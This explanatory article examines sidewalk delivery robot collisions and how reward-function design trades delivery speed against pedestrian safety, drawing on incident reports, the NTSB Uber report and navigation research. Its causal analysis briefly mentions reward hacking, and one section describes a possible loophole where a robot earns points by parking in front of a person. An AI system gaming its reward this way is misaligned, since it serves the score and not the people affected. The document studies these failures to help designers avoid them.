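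Reversing takes time, so the robot did not move like one rewarded only for speed. The first reversal looks like a safety behaviour, since backing away from a garage entrance gets the robot out of a car's way. The robot could have reversed again because it falsely detected another car. In that case, the designers may have protected against a collision in front without giving enough weight to people behind, which would be a fault in the objective or in a hand-written rule. A blind spot at the rear or a command from the remote operator could also explain the movement. The robot stopped just short of Perez, which suggests that it could detect a person behind it, but the operator might have stopped it, or the manoeuvre might have happened to end there.

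The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee* lists the case under "lack of capability or robustness". That label is weak evidence about the cause, because an automated classifier assigned it and nobody corrected it. The same classifier also tagged the incident as unfair discrimination.

### The collisions with Avride robots

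Conor Shannon was cycling home from work in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 22 October 2025 when he collided with an Avride robot in a bike lane on Varick Street. He went over the handlebars, lost consciousness, and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. He told Newsweek that the robot had appeared right in front of him, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*. His memory of the aftermath is hazy, but in News 12 New Jersey's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026), a witness, Sarah Ahern, supports his account of the collision, saying the robot pulled into the street directly into his path.

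Avride said it knew of the collision but could not comment on a legal matter. It added that its robots are programmed to follow traffic laws and safety regulations. Shannon's lawyer had not yet filed a suit as of 15 May 2026, despite News 12's headline of 11 May. On 22 May the lawyer's firm, Davis, Saperstein & Salomon (2026), said only that Shannon had hired him to pursue claims against Avride and Uber, whose deliveries Avride's robots carry.

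Of the four cases, this one most resembles the speed-only robot, which would cut across a cyclist's path to save two seconds. But an error in perception or prediction could explain it equally well. A cyclist 15 metres away at 20 km/h arrives in 2.7 seconds. If the robot's software wrongly estimated the speed at 10 km/h, it would calculate an arrival time of 5.4 seconds, which might be plenty of time to cross the lane. Even a robot with an excellent objective would then make the same dangerous move.

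The Austin case is older and even less clear. A man riding an electric bicycle collided with an Avride robot on Berkman Drive on 10 September 2024. He alleges in his suit that the robot failed to yield at an intersection, and he is seeking up to $250,000. Avride denied all the allegations, asked for a jury trial and said the cyclist's own negligence had contributed, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025), an AI-assisted summary of local reporting. Such general denials are routine and give no information about the cause. Neither side had filed evidence with the court by the start of October 2025, the latest date covered by a public account.

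In spring 2026, an Avride delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia and, by her account, came at her once or twice more. She had a scratch. An Avride spokesperson said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) that the robot was "completing a turning maneuver that had already been initiated" when it made minor contact, and that its sensors don't depend on lighting.

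This explanation doesn't mention a failure to detect her. It suggests that once a turn had begun, the software didn't stop it in time to avoid someone in the way. That could be a planning problem, perhaps because the planner penalized abandoning a turn too heavily or checked the path only at the start. But the one-sentence statement would also be true if the sensors had missed her. Avride said it had taken measures to make a repeat less likely, without saying what they were.

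### What would show that an objective was to blame?

A robot's software usually records what it detected and which movement it chose. Investigators could use that record and the design documents to distinguish between the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The objective left something out | The software detected the person and predicted a close pass, but this path still had the best score |
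| Reward hacking | The robot kept scoring well with movements that did nothing for the delivery |
| Training fell short | The reward function scored the movement badly, but the trained policy chose it anyway |
| Faulty perception | The person was missing from the list of detected objects, or had the wrong position or speed |

Investigators would also need the commands sent by remote operators, since the suit in Tempe alleges that one may have steered the robot. It would also help to know what a company changed after a collision. If Avride's measures in Philadelphia consisted of a larger penalty for passing close to people, that would suggest it had found a fault in the objective, whereas a new sensor setting would suggest a fault in perception.

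Lawsuits may reveal some of these records. In discovery, a stage of US civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other. Shannon's lawyer has said he expects discovery to show that Avride needs data from public streets to make its robots safer. But cases often settle before such documents become public.

The robots' behaviour after the collisions gives a small clue about their design. Ahern said the Jersey City robot quickly tried to turn and finish its delivery, and she had to block it with her leg. The robot in Tempe waited for a while and then drove off, almost into the path of a car. An objective that counted only the delivery would favour leaving, or perhaps neither robot detected that it had hit a person. Either way, the robots apparently had no working rule to stay until someone had checked on the injured person.

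Some crashes without injuries point more clearly to a failure of perception. In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania say clean glass is harder for a robot to detect than a dirty surface (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, 2026). Serve Robotics, which operated one of the robots, called such incidents extremely rare and said it would pay for the repair. Even a robot told only to be fast would have avoided the glass if it had detected it, since the crash stopped the delivery.

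### A documented trade-off in a test car

Investigators did obtain the records in one well-known death, though it involved a car, which is far heavier and faster than a sidewalk robot. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The following timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

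| Time before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg, but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed the classification several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | Predicted a collision and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0 s | Hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

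Part of this was faulty perception. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they were concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that wasn't there. During that second, the software suppressed its response while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Some such filter is arguably reasonable, since needless hard braking can cause a crash from behind. But the delay was most dangerous in real emergencies, when the car needed to respond immediately.

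A second design choice made things worse. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down only gradually. This treats every unavoidable collision as equally bad, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower one. The invented score for the speed-only robot also didn't distinguish slower collisions from faster ones. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision.

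The Safety Board identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than either choice. She had been looking at her phone. The Board listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The report documents that engineers weighed smooth driving against emergency braking and chose a balance that left a pedestrian with less protection, but it doesn't show that a bad objective killed Herzberg. Without access to the software's records and its designers, investigators would have known only that the car braked too late, and might have blamed its sensors.

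Designers of sidewalk robots face the same trade-off. A robot that stops for every doubtful detection, such as a shadow, will block the sidewalk and deliver cold food, but one that ignores such detections will sometimes ignore a person.

### Near misses and who gives way

Most encounters between robots and people end without contact. Researchers have studied these encounters by filming robots, watching them on the street and collecting videos from the internet.

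Gehrke and colleagues (2023), in *Observed Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, used video recorded on the campus of Northern Arizona University. They measured how close people came to a collision by post-encroachment time, which is the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it:

post-encroachment time = t₂ − t₁

Here t₁ is the moment the first party clears the spot and t₂ is the moment the second arrives. If a robot clears the spot at 10.0 seconds and a cyclist reaches it at 11.0 seconds, the value is one second. A cyclist travelling at 5 m/s would have been five metres away when the robot cleared the spot. Researchers can use this measure to study danger without waiting for injuries.

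Post-encroachment time is a flawed way to judge a robot's objective, because a robot could score well by making everyone else wait. If a pedestrian sees the robot coming and stops for three seconds to let it through, the post-encroachment time rises and the encounter looks safer. To find out who gave way, researchers also have to record who slowed down, stopped or changed direction.

Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed delivery robots in a public trial by the city of Pittsburgh and interviewed passers-by. They saw robots distract adults, children and dogs and get in their way, and saw people stop to help robots that were stuck. They also learned of problems the robots could cause for people with disabilities. The study was qualitative, so it shows what kinds of things happen but not how often.

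For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments on them. The needs they identified include better ways for a robot to negotiate a path with several people at once and to make clear when it needs help. People tend to film what is funny, strange or alarming, so the videos can't show how common such events are, but they include situations that a researcher standing on one street corner might never see.

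Wheelchair users have less room than other pedestrians to move out of a robot's way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described being caught in a road because a Starship robot was standing on the ramp she needed to reach the sidewalk. The university then paused its trial of the robots. A penalty for collisions would not apply to a robot waiting on a ramp, because it is not moving towards anyone. The ramp may even be the fastest place to wait, because the robot can start across as soon as the light changes. Ackerman's account is therefore consistent with an objective that left out other people's need for the ramp, although a robot that was stuck or had lost its connection would also have blocked it.

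Other sidewalk robots have collided with vehicles without hurting anyone. In May 2026, an Avride robot in Philadelphia entered a crosswalk against a stop signal and collided with a truck, which damaged one of the robot's wheels. In Tallinn in 2020, a delivery robot ran into the wheel of a turning bus. These incidents differ from the 2026 bus collision mainly in how the other driver reacted and who was standing at the time.

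### The missing injury rate

The figures now public are not enough to calculate how often sidewalk robots hurt people. A rate requires the number of injuries and the distance the robots travelled over the same period, and no city or state appears to publish the two together.

In the United States, no federal agency is clearly responsible for sidewalk robots. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it suggested the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees motor vehicles. A spokesperson for that agency said a slow robot that travels mostly on sidewalks is not a motor vehicle under the relevant law, and referred complaints to state and local authorities.

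Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents to its transportation department within 24 hours. The department said Gordon-Washington's collision was the first officially reported in the state. Avride filed the report as required, but told the newspaper that it has no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates. Gordon-Washington made about ten phone calls to tell everyone who might be responsible, and thought many people would not bother.

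Unofficial sources are poor substitutes for official records. More than 1,000 people have filled in the incident field of a Chicago petition against sidewalk robots, but nobody has checked the entries, and people who sign the petition already object to the robots. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. These collections help people find cases, but robots will seem more dangerous in a city with more reporters.

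Company statements need a similar check. Serve Robotics said its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. A rule of thumb from statistics gives an idea of what such a record can establish. If n deliveries pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 300,000 deliveries, that is one serious incident per 100,000. A fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would then have one about every 100 days. The company also decides what counts as serious, so the record may leave out events that the person on the ground would include.

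Starship's robots have traveled more than 6 million miles in total, but we can't calculate their injury rate without a complete count of injuries over that distance. If three injuries were on record, for example, the recorded rate would be one per 2 million miles. If those three were only a tenth of all injuries, the true rate would be one per 200,000 miles.

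## Is it enough to penalise collisions?

An engineer who learned that the speed-only robot was hitting people would probably add a penalty for collisions. Designers usually combine several terms in a weighted sum, and each weight sets how much its term counts:

r = a × progress − b × time − c × collision − e × closeness

Progress is how much closer the robot gets to its goal during a step, and time is the length of the step. Collision is 1 if the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise. Closeness grows as the robot gets nearer to a person. Dividing c by b gives the penalty weight in seconds, which is how long a delay the robot will accept to avoid one collision.

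A penalty like this does help. *The One RING* (2024) describes a navigation policy for many kinds of indoor robot. Its reward at first included no collision penalty, but the policy still learned to avoid some collisions because they wasted time. Adding a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of trips without any collision from 46.90% to 60.57%. About two trips in five still included a collision.

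### How large must the penalty be?

In the invented 400-metre trip, the slow robot takes 167 seconds longer than the fast one and causes 0.00198 fewer collisions on average. If each second costs one point, the slow trip scores better only when the penalty weight w satisfies

w > 167 ÷ 0.00198 ≈ 84,000

The penalty for a collision therefore has to be as large as the penalty for 23 hours of delay. An engineer might choose 1,000 points, since that is ten times what the robot loses on a whole fast trip. But the fast robot would then lose only about two points per trip to collisions on average, and it would keep driving fast.

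The threshold also depends on how well the robot estimates its chance of hitting people.

| Estimated chance of hitting each person, fast and slow | Penalty needed | The same penalty as delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 8,400 points | 2.3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 84,000 points | 23 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 | 840,000 points | nearly 10 days |

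Suppose the middle row is true and the engineer sets the penalty at 100,000 points, which should be enough. If the robot's estimates of collision risk are ten times too low, it calculates an expected penalty of only 20 points per trip, so it drives fast and hits someone once in 500 trips. If its estimates are too high instead, it only loses time.

An error of this size would be easy to make. The estimate for the higher speed matters most, and the company could measure it directly only by letting robots hit people. A simulator avoids that, but its estimate depends on how the simulated pedestrians behave.

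Even with perfect estimates, a fixed penalty protects each pedestrian less on a quiet street than on a busy one. With two pedestrians instead of 20, driving fast adds a tenth as many collisions, so the robot with the 100,000-point penalty speeds up. Fewer people are at risk, which is a reason to allow this, but each of them faces the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being hit that was unacceptable on the busy street.

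### Checking a reward function on paper

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) devised eight simple checks for common mistakes in reward functions. They examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. The checks also apply to a sidewalk robot.

| Check | What an engineer would ask about a sidewalk robot |
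|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving, such as facing the goal, instead of a result? |
| Order of preference | When people agree that one trip is better than another, does it also score better? |
| Risk tolerance | How often could the robot hit someone before staying put would score better? |
| Loopholes | Does the trained robot do something bad that the reward pays for? |
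| Missing attributes | Does something that people care about have no effect on the score? |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same result? |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the trained robot looked right? |
| Incomplete description | Have they published the whole reward, the length of a step, the rules for ending a trip and the rate at which later points lose value? |

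The check on risk tolerance needs three totals. S is the score for a successful trip, C the score for a trip with a collision, and I the score for staying put. If a share p of trips includes a collision, driving scores (1 − p) × S + p × C on average. This equals I when

p = (S − I) ÷ (S − C)

The robot scores better by driving if it collides less often than this rate, and by staying where it is if it collides more often. An engineer can divide the length of a trip by p to get the distance per collision, then compare that with the record of human drivers.

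Suppose the slow robot earns 2,000 points for a delivery, loses 267 on the trip, and loses 84,000 for a collision, which doesn't stop the delivery. S is then 1,733, I is 0, and p is 1,733 ÷ 84,000, or about 0.021. Driving would score better than staying put even if the robot hit someone on one delivery in 48, or once every 19 km. The penalty would have to be about 87 million points, equivalent to nearly three years of delay, for staying put to score better whenever the robot hits someone more than once in 50,000 deliveries.

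A penalty large enough to make the robot choose the lower speed can still be far too small to stop a dangerous robot from going out at all. A designer could also start with the collision rate that people will accept and calculate the penalty that produces it. Mathematicians call this penalty a Lagrange multiplier.

### What crowd-navigation researchers pay their robots for

Researchers who train robots to move through crowds usually publish their reward weights. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses all four terms of the weighted sum. The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and 4 for each metre of progress. It loses 20 for hitting someone, up to 2.5 per step for coming within 25 cm of a person, and 0.025 for every step. *NavIsaacLab* (2026), *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) and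 *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) use similar rewards with different numbers.

| Reward function | Reaching the goal | Hitting a person | Closeness costs points within | Collision rate at which staying put scores the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* | +1 | −0.5 | 20 cm | 67% |
| *NavIsaacLab* | +20 | −20 | 90 cm | 50% |
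| *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos* | +5 | −5 | No such term | 50% |
| *H2INT* | +10 | −20 | 25 cm | 33% |

The last column uses a simplified version of Knox and colleagues' check. It counts only the points for reaching the goal and for hitting a person, scores staying put as zero, and assumes that a collision ends the trip. Including points for progress would raise the figures. By this measure, the first reward function favours driving over staying put even if the robot hits someone on three trips out of five.

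Robots trained this way hit people much less often than that, because a trip without a collision still scores better than a trip with one. The policy in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos* hit pedestrians in 3.7% of runs, at an average speed of 1.28 m/s. The weights also suit the places where the robots train. In a dense simulated crowd, careless driving might save 10 seconds and raise the chance of a collision by 10 percentage points, so a penalty worth 100 seconds would be enough to prevent it. On the invented sidewalk, fast driving saves 167 seconds and raises the chance of a collision by only 0.2 percentage points, so a robot given the same penalty there would drive fast.

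In *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested their method on a delivery robot in a crowded corridor about 300 metres long. During training in a simulator, the robot lost 10 points for each time step and 150 for a collision at 0.4 m/s or faster. If each step lasts one second, the interval at which the system updated its plan's weights, such a collision carried the same penalty as 15 seconds of driving. The robot lost 50 points for a slower collision, because the team's safety tests had found that these did little damage. It lost 1,500 for running out of time or for repeatedly failing to find a safe path.

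### Two prices for waiting

A robot among people sometimes has to stop and wait, so its behaviour depends on the penalty for waiting as well as the penalty for collisions. Two recent systems set very different penalties.

In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) reward the robot for speed only while nobody is in its way. The robot loses 0.02 points in each 0.15-second step and gains them back by driving at full speed. The speed reward stops when a pedestrian is within 1.5 metres and inside a 90-degree sector in front of the robot. While someone is there, the robot gains points for standing almost still and loses points for moving, and both amounts grow as the person gets closer.

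The penalties also depend on who had the chance to avoid the collision. The robot loses 50 points for driving into a pedestrian in the frontal sector, but only 3.5 for other contact, such as a person walking into it while it is stationary. It loses 9 for running out of time. During training, the simulated pedestrians don't react to the robot, so it can't learn to save time by making them jump aside.

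In simulated tests with pedestrians who did react, the new robot reached its goal in 95.1% of runs. It drove into a person or an obstacle in 3.3%, had some other contact with a person in 0.9%, and ran out of time in 0.7%. A standard planner that treats people as ordinary obstacles drove into a person or an obstacle in only 0.9% of runs, but it ran out of time in 20.1%. The new robot stood still for only 32.4% of the time that someone was in its frontal sector.

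We can't tell from these results how much the speed rule contributed, because Vaglio and colleagues did not train a robot without it. Other parts of the system clearly had a large effect. When the team trained the robot on pedestrians drawn as plain discs instead of pairs of moving legs, it drove into people or obstacles in 24.5% of runs. Robots trained with two other algorithms and the same reward did so in 10.1% and 14.6% of runs.

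The reward for waiting also leaves a possible loophole. A robot that parked 75 cm in front of someone standing still would gain 0.05 points per step and lose 0.02, a net gain of 15 points over the longest permitted trip, and then lose only 9 for running out of time. The trained robot rarely ran out of time, so it evidently did not learn to do this, but an engineer who changed the other weights would have to check again.

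*TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2027; released early, in November 2026) penalises waiting much more heavily. Its service robot is designed for places like corridors and lobbies. The reward has nine weighted terms, including rewards for progress, for forward motion and for moving while facing the goal, and penalties for closeness and for an approaching collision. At the end of a trip, the robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for hitting a pedestrian or a wall or for running out of time.

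They ran 10,000 simulated trips with each size of crowd, in a room 10 metres square.

| Pedestrians in the room | Reached the goal | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |

The robot almost never got stuck, but with ten pedestrians about one trip in six ended in a collision. Malmir and colleagues think the two results most plausibly have the same cause. The robot gained points for moving forward and lost as many for a timeout as for a collision, which discouraged waiting. If we count only the points given at the end of a trip, p in the risk check is (50 + 50) ÷ (50 + 50), or 100%, so staying put until time ran out would score no better than a certain collision. This calculation is approximate because the training method also adds an estimate of future reward at a timeout.

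Discounting, the practice of giving later points less value, probably increased the robot's incentive to hurry. Each step lasted a sixtieth of a second, and points lost 0.5% of their value per step. Reaching the goal three seconds later was therefore worth about 41% as much.

Besides the reward, the simulated pedestrians' behaviour may have contributed to the collisions. They steered around the robot but did not slow down for it, so many of them walked into it. In simulations with ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of the collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%. When Malmir and colleagues made the trained robot stop whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away, the collision rate with ten pedestrians rose to 30.9%, because people walked into the stopped robot.

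Malmir and colleagues did not train a second robot with a smaller timeout penalty, so the effect of the reward is a plausible explanation that they have not measured. Real people would usually stop or walk round a stationary robot, so a temporary stop would be the safer failure. For use among people, they call for an explicit limit on collisions instead of another reward weight.

### The same weights in different places

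Cao and colleagues also tested the effect of raising the weight on a single penalty. Their planner adds up penalties for time, exceeding speed and acceleration limits, turning quickly, and coming near obstacles or people. They ran it 100 times in each of three simulated places and counted the runs in which the robot hit something at more than 0.4 m/s.

| Planner's weights | Obstacles and people | Dense crowd | Narrow indoor space |
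|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Avoiding people raised to 5 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Speed and acceleration limits raised to 5 | 7 | 67 | 73 |
| Time raised to 5 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Adjusted by a neural network during the trip | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Giving more weight to avoiding people almost tripled the number of runs with a collision in the first location and nearly quadrupled it in the third. The robot turned sharply and fast to get away from people, so it could not follow its planned path accurately and ran into obstacles. Giving more weight to the speed and acceleration limits fixed this among obstacles, but the robot then got stuck in the crowd and in the narrow space.

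The neural network did better because it could change the weights every second. In a dense crowd, it raised the weight on avoiding people to more than ten times the value it used when nobody was around. People still chose how much a collision counted relative to lost time, because the network learned from the reward that set a fast collision at 150 points and a time step at 10.

Designers often find such numbers by trial and error, the seventh of Knox and colleagues' checks. Vaglio and colleagues chose their weights through preliminary training runs. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), which trains simulated pedestrians, started from earlier papers' values and adjusted them by hand until the behaviour looked reasonable. This is a practical way to get a working robot, but the resulting numbers may suit only the designers' simulator and training method.

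### Too few collisions to learn from

In reinforcement learning, the penalty affects the policy only if the robot sometimes collides with someone during training. The slow robot in the invented example hits someone once in 50,000 trips. Malmir and colleagues trained their robot on about 150 days of simulated experience, enough for about 48,600 of those trips and therefore about one collision. A penalty of 84,000 points would not affect the policy until that collision, and would then change it drastically in response to a single event.

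Because collisions are rare, designers make them common in the simulator, for example by filling it with people. *SEA-Nav* (2026) describes another method, used to train four-legged robots to move through cluttered spaces. It returns the robot to a point about two seconds before a collision so that the robot can practise the difficult moment repeatedly. Both methods give the robot more to learn from, but it learns to avoid only the kinds of collision that the simulator can produce. Collisions also become more common in training than on a real street, so a designer can't estimate the real risk from the training results.

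A larger penalty creates a different problem early in training, when the robot moves almost at random. Suppose it hits someone on 30% of its first trips, a collision deducts 84,000 points, and a successful trip earns 1,733. Trying to drive then loses about 24,000 points per trip on average, while standing still loses nothing, so the robot can learn to stand still long before it learns to steer.

The experiments in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* support the same conclusion. Its simulated pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, when reaching the goal was worth 10. They did worse when the penalty was much higher or lower. The paper also considered rewarding them simply for using little energy, as people do when they walk. When points lost 1% of their value at each step, the best policy under that reward was to stand still, because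 the pedestrians lost points for walking immediately but benefited from arriving only later.

*SEA-Nav* tries to avoid this by changing the rules during training. At first a collision often doesn't end the attempt, so the robot can keep exploring and learn to reach its goal. As the robot improves, a collision ends the attempt more often, and the robot gets more practice at avoiding them. Even so, it may not be clear why a robot stands still. Malmir and colleagues trained eight more policies to test one part of their system. All eight drove normally when at least one pedestrian was present, but six stood still when there were none.

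### Harm without contact

A collision penalty scores every distance short of contact the same. If a detour takes longer, the best-scoring path runs right along the edge of the obstacle. Hao (2026) tested this in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* with a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars without observing their size or exact position.

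With only a collision penalty, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillars. When Hao then enlarged their radius from 30 mm to 55 mm, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Hao got a margin reliably by adding a closeness term that starts at 80 mm from the pillar:

closeness = ((80 − gap) ÷ 80)²

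This term is 0 at 80 mm, 0.25 at 40 mm and 1 at contact. With it, the arm kept 47.9 mm from the pillars, succeeded more than 88% of the time at every size tested, and took a path about 19% longer. Pedestrians differ from pillars, but a person who stumbles or steps sideways also takes up more room than the robot expected, and a robot passing one centimetre away has no time to react.

A penalty for getting too close still doesn't account for people whom the robot frightens or drives off the sidewalk. Under the reward in *H2INT*, a robot could pass 30 cm from an elderly man at full speed without penalty. If it came within 10 cm of a woman on a narrow sidewalk, it would lose 1.5 points per time step. If she then stepped into the road to get away and the gap grew to 50 cm, the penalty would fall to zero.

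Some designers have reduced parts of this problem. In Vaglio and colleagues' reward, the penalty for being close to someone is twice as large at full speed as at a standstill, so rushing past someone is penalised more than standing beside them. Cao and colleagues penalise fast turns because a sudden change of direction can make people anxious and force them to react. To penalise the robot for the woman's step into the road, a designer would also have to estimate where she would have walked if the robot had not been there, much as Sun and colleagues did for drivers with their courtesy term.

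### Keeping speed and safety as separate scores

A designer can also leave the scores separate. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the robot receives one score for each objective, and the designer compares policies on all of them before deciding how much each should count. Here are four invented policies for the 400-metre trip:

| Policy | Average trip | Collisions per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
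| 4 m/s | 100 s | 200 |
| 2.5 m/s | 160 s | 20 |
| 2.5 m/s, by way of a busy plaza | 170 s | 60 |
| 1.5 m/s | 267 s | 2 |

The route through the plaza is never worth choosing, because the direct route at the same speed is both quicker and safer. For each of the other three policies, no alternative improves one score without worsening the other. Researchers call the set of such policies the Pareto front.

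The front shows how much extra travel time each gain in safety requires. Slowing from 4 to 2.5 m/s adds 60 seconds per trip and prevents 180 collisions per 100,000 trips, or about 33,000 seconds per collision prevented. Slowing further to 1.5 m/s adds about 590,000 seconds per collision prevented. A penalty of 84,000 points falls between these two figures, so a designer who chose it would get 2.5 m/s if that speed were available.

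The front can also contain options that don't score best under any penalty weight. If the middle speed caused 150 collisions instead of 20, it would outscore the fast speed only with a penalty above 120,000 points and the slow speed only with one below 72,000. No penalty meets both conditions, so maximising a weighted sum would never lead to the middle speed, even though it would still be a possible compromise.

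*Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) ranks safety above speed instead of adding the two scores. One neural network estimates how safe each action of a simulated car is, and another estimates how well the action keeps to the desired speed. The car discards every action whose safety score is too far below the best one, then picks the remaining action with the best speed score.

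They compared two cars of this kind with two that learned from the sum of the same rewards. Each drove 100 trips in the streets where it had trained and was also tested in unfamiliar ones. The cars with separate scores had no collisions, while the others collided in 2% to 4% of trips. The cars with separate scores also drove faster, averaging 5.5 to 6.0 m/s against 3.4 to 5.1 m/s, and stopped less often. The speed result suggests that the summed reward made the other cars brake with little benefit. The safety result is weaker, since a car with a true collision rate of 3% could complete 100 trips without a collision.

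Scoring safety separately doesn't by itself make a robot safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that whether a policy that treats safety as one more objective meets a safety requirement depends on the preference someone gives it. For their car, Deshpande and colleagues had to decide how much less safe than the safest action an acceptable action could be. That threshold is easier to explain to a city official than a penalty of 84,000 points, but setting it still means choosing how much risk to accept.

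*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) can approximate a whole set of best trade-offs between objectives within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods that ran on ordinary processors. For example, it found ways of walking for a simulated humanoid robot that balance six objectives, including smoothness and efficiency.

Some researchers exclude collisions from the trade-offs between objectives. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), a truck operator can trade the cost of the driver's time against the cost of energy, but only among policies that completed every test drive without a collision. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people can tell a robot in ordinary language to go faster or keep further away, and the robot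 adjusts without retraining. Avoiding collisions remains a basic requirement, separate from these preferences.

The person who gives a sidewalk robot such instructions would probably work for the delivery company or be a customer waiting for a meal. In the invented table, choosing 2.5 m/s over 1.5 m/s makes each delivery 107 seconds faster and causes 18 more collisions per 100,000 trips. The company and its customers benefit from the faster deliveries, but the people on the sidewalk suffer the collisions and have no say in the robot's speed unless a public authority gives them one.

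## What does a speed limit prevent, and what does it miss?

A speed limit restricts what a robot can do without changing its objective. The robot on the hypothetical 400-metre trip would still lose a point every second, but under a limit of 1.5 m/s it could not drive at 4 m/s. Nobody would have to work out that the collision penalty must exceed 84,000 points.

### Stopping distance and energy

Stopping distance is how far a robot travels between the moment a hazard can be seen and standstill. For a reaction time t, while the software detects the hazard and applies the brakes, the robot continues at its speed v. It then slows at a steady braking rate a, which takes v ÷ a seconds at an average speed of v ÷ 2. Adding the two distances gives

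stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

The harm a collision can do depends partly on kinetic energy, the energy a robot has because it is moving. For a robot of mass m,

kinetic energy = ½ × m × v²

Suppose the invented 50 kg robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². At 4 m/s it needs 5.2 metres to stop, 1.2 metres before it starts to brake and 4 metres while braking, and it has 400 joules of kinetic energy. At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.0 metre and has 56 joules. Going 2.7 times as fast therefore takes about five times the stopping distance and gives the robot about seven times the energy.

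If someone steps out three metres ahead, the slow robot stops with two metres to spare. The fast robot is still moving at about 3 m/s when it reaches them. The difference is wider on wet leaves that halve the braking rate, where the slow robot needs 1.6 metres to stop and the fast one needs 9.2.

Only part of the kinetic energy goes into the collision if the person is free to move, because the robot also pushes them along. If the two move off together, the energy absorbed in the impact is

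½ × (m × M ÷ (m + M)) × v²

where M is the person's mass. A 50 kg robot that hits a 20 kg child at 4 m/s puts 114 joules into the impact. A 200 kg robot at the same speed puts in 145 joules, only 27% more, while halving the speed of either robot cuts the figure by three quarters. Weight matters much more when the child is against a wall and can't be pushed away. Nearly all of the robot's energy can then go into crushing, which is 400 joules for the light robot and 1,600 for the heavy one.

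### What crash tests have measured

Energy alone doesn't predict an injury, so researchers drive robots into dummies fitted with sensors. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, tested a service robot against an adult dummy and a child dummy. At 3.1 m/s (6.9 mph), they estimated these risks:

| Injury | Who | Risk in a collision at 3.1 m/s |
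|---|---|---|
| Serious chest injury | Child | 50% |
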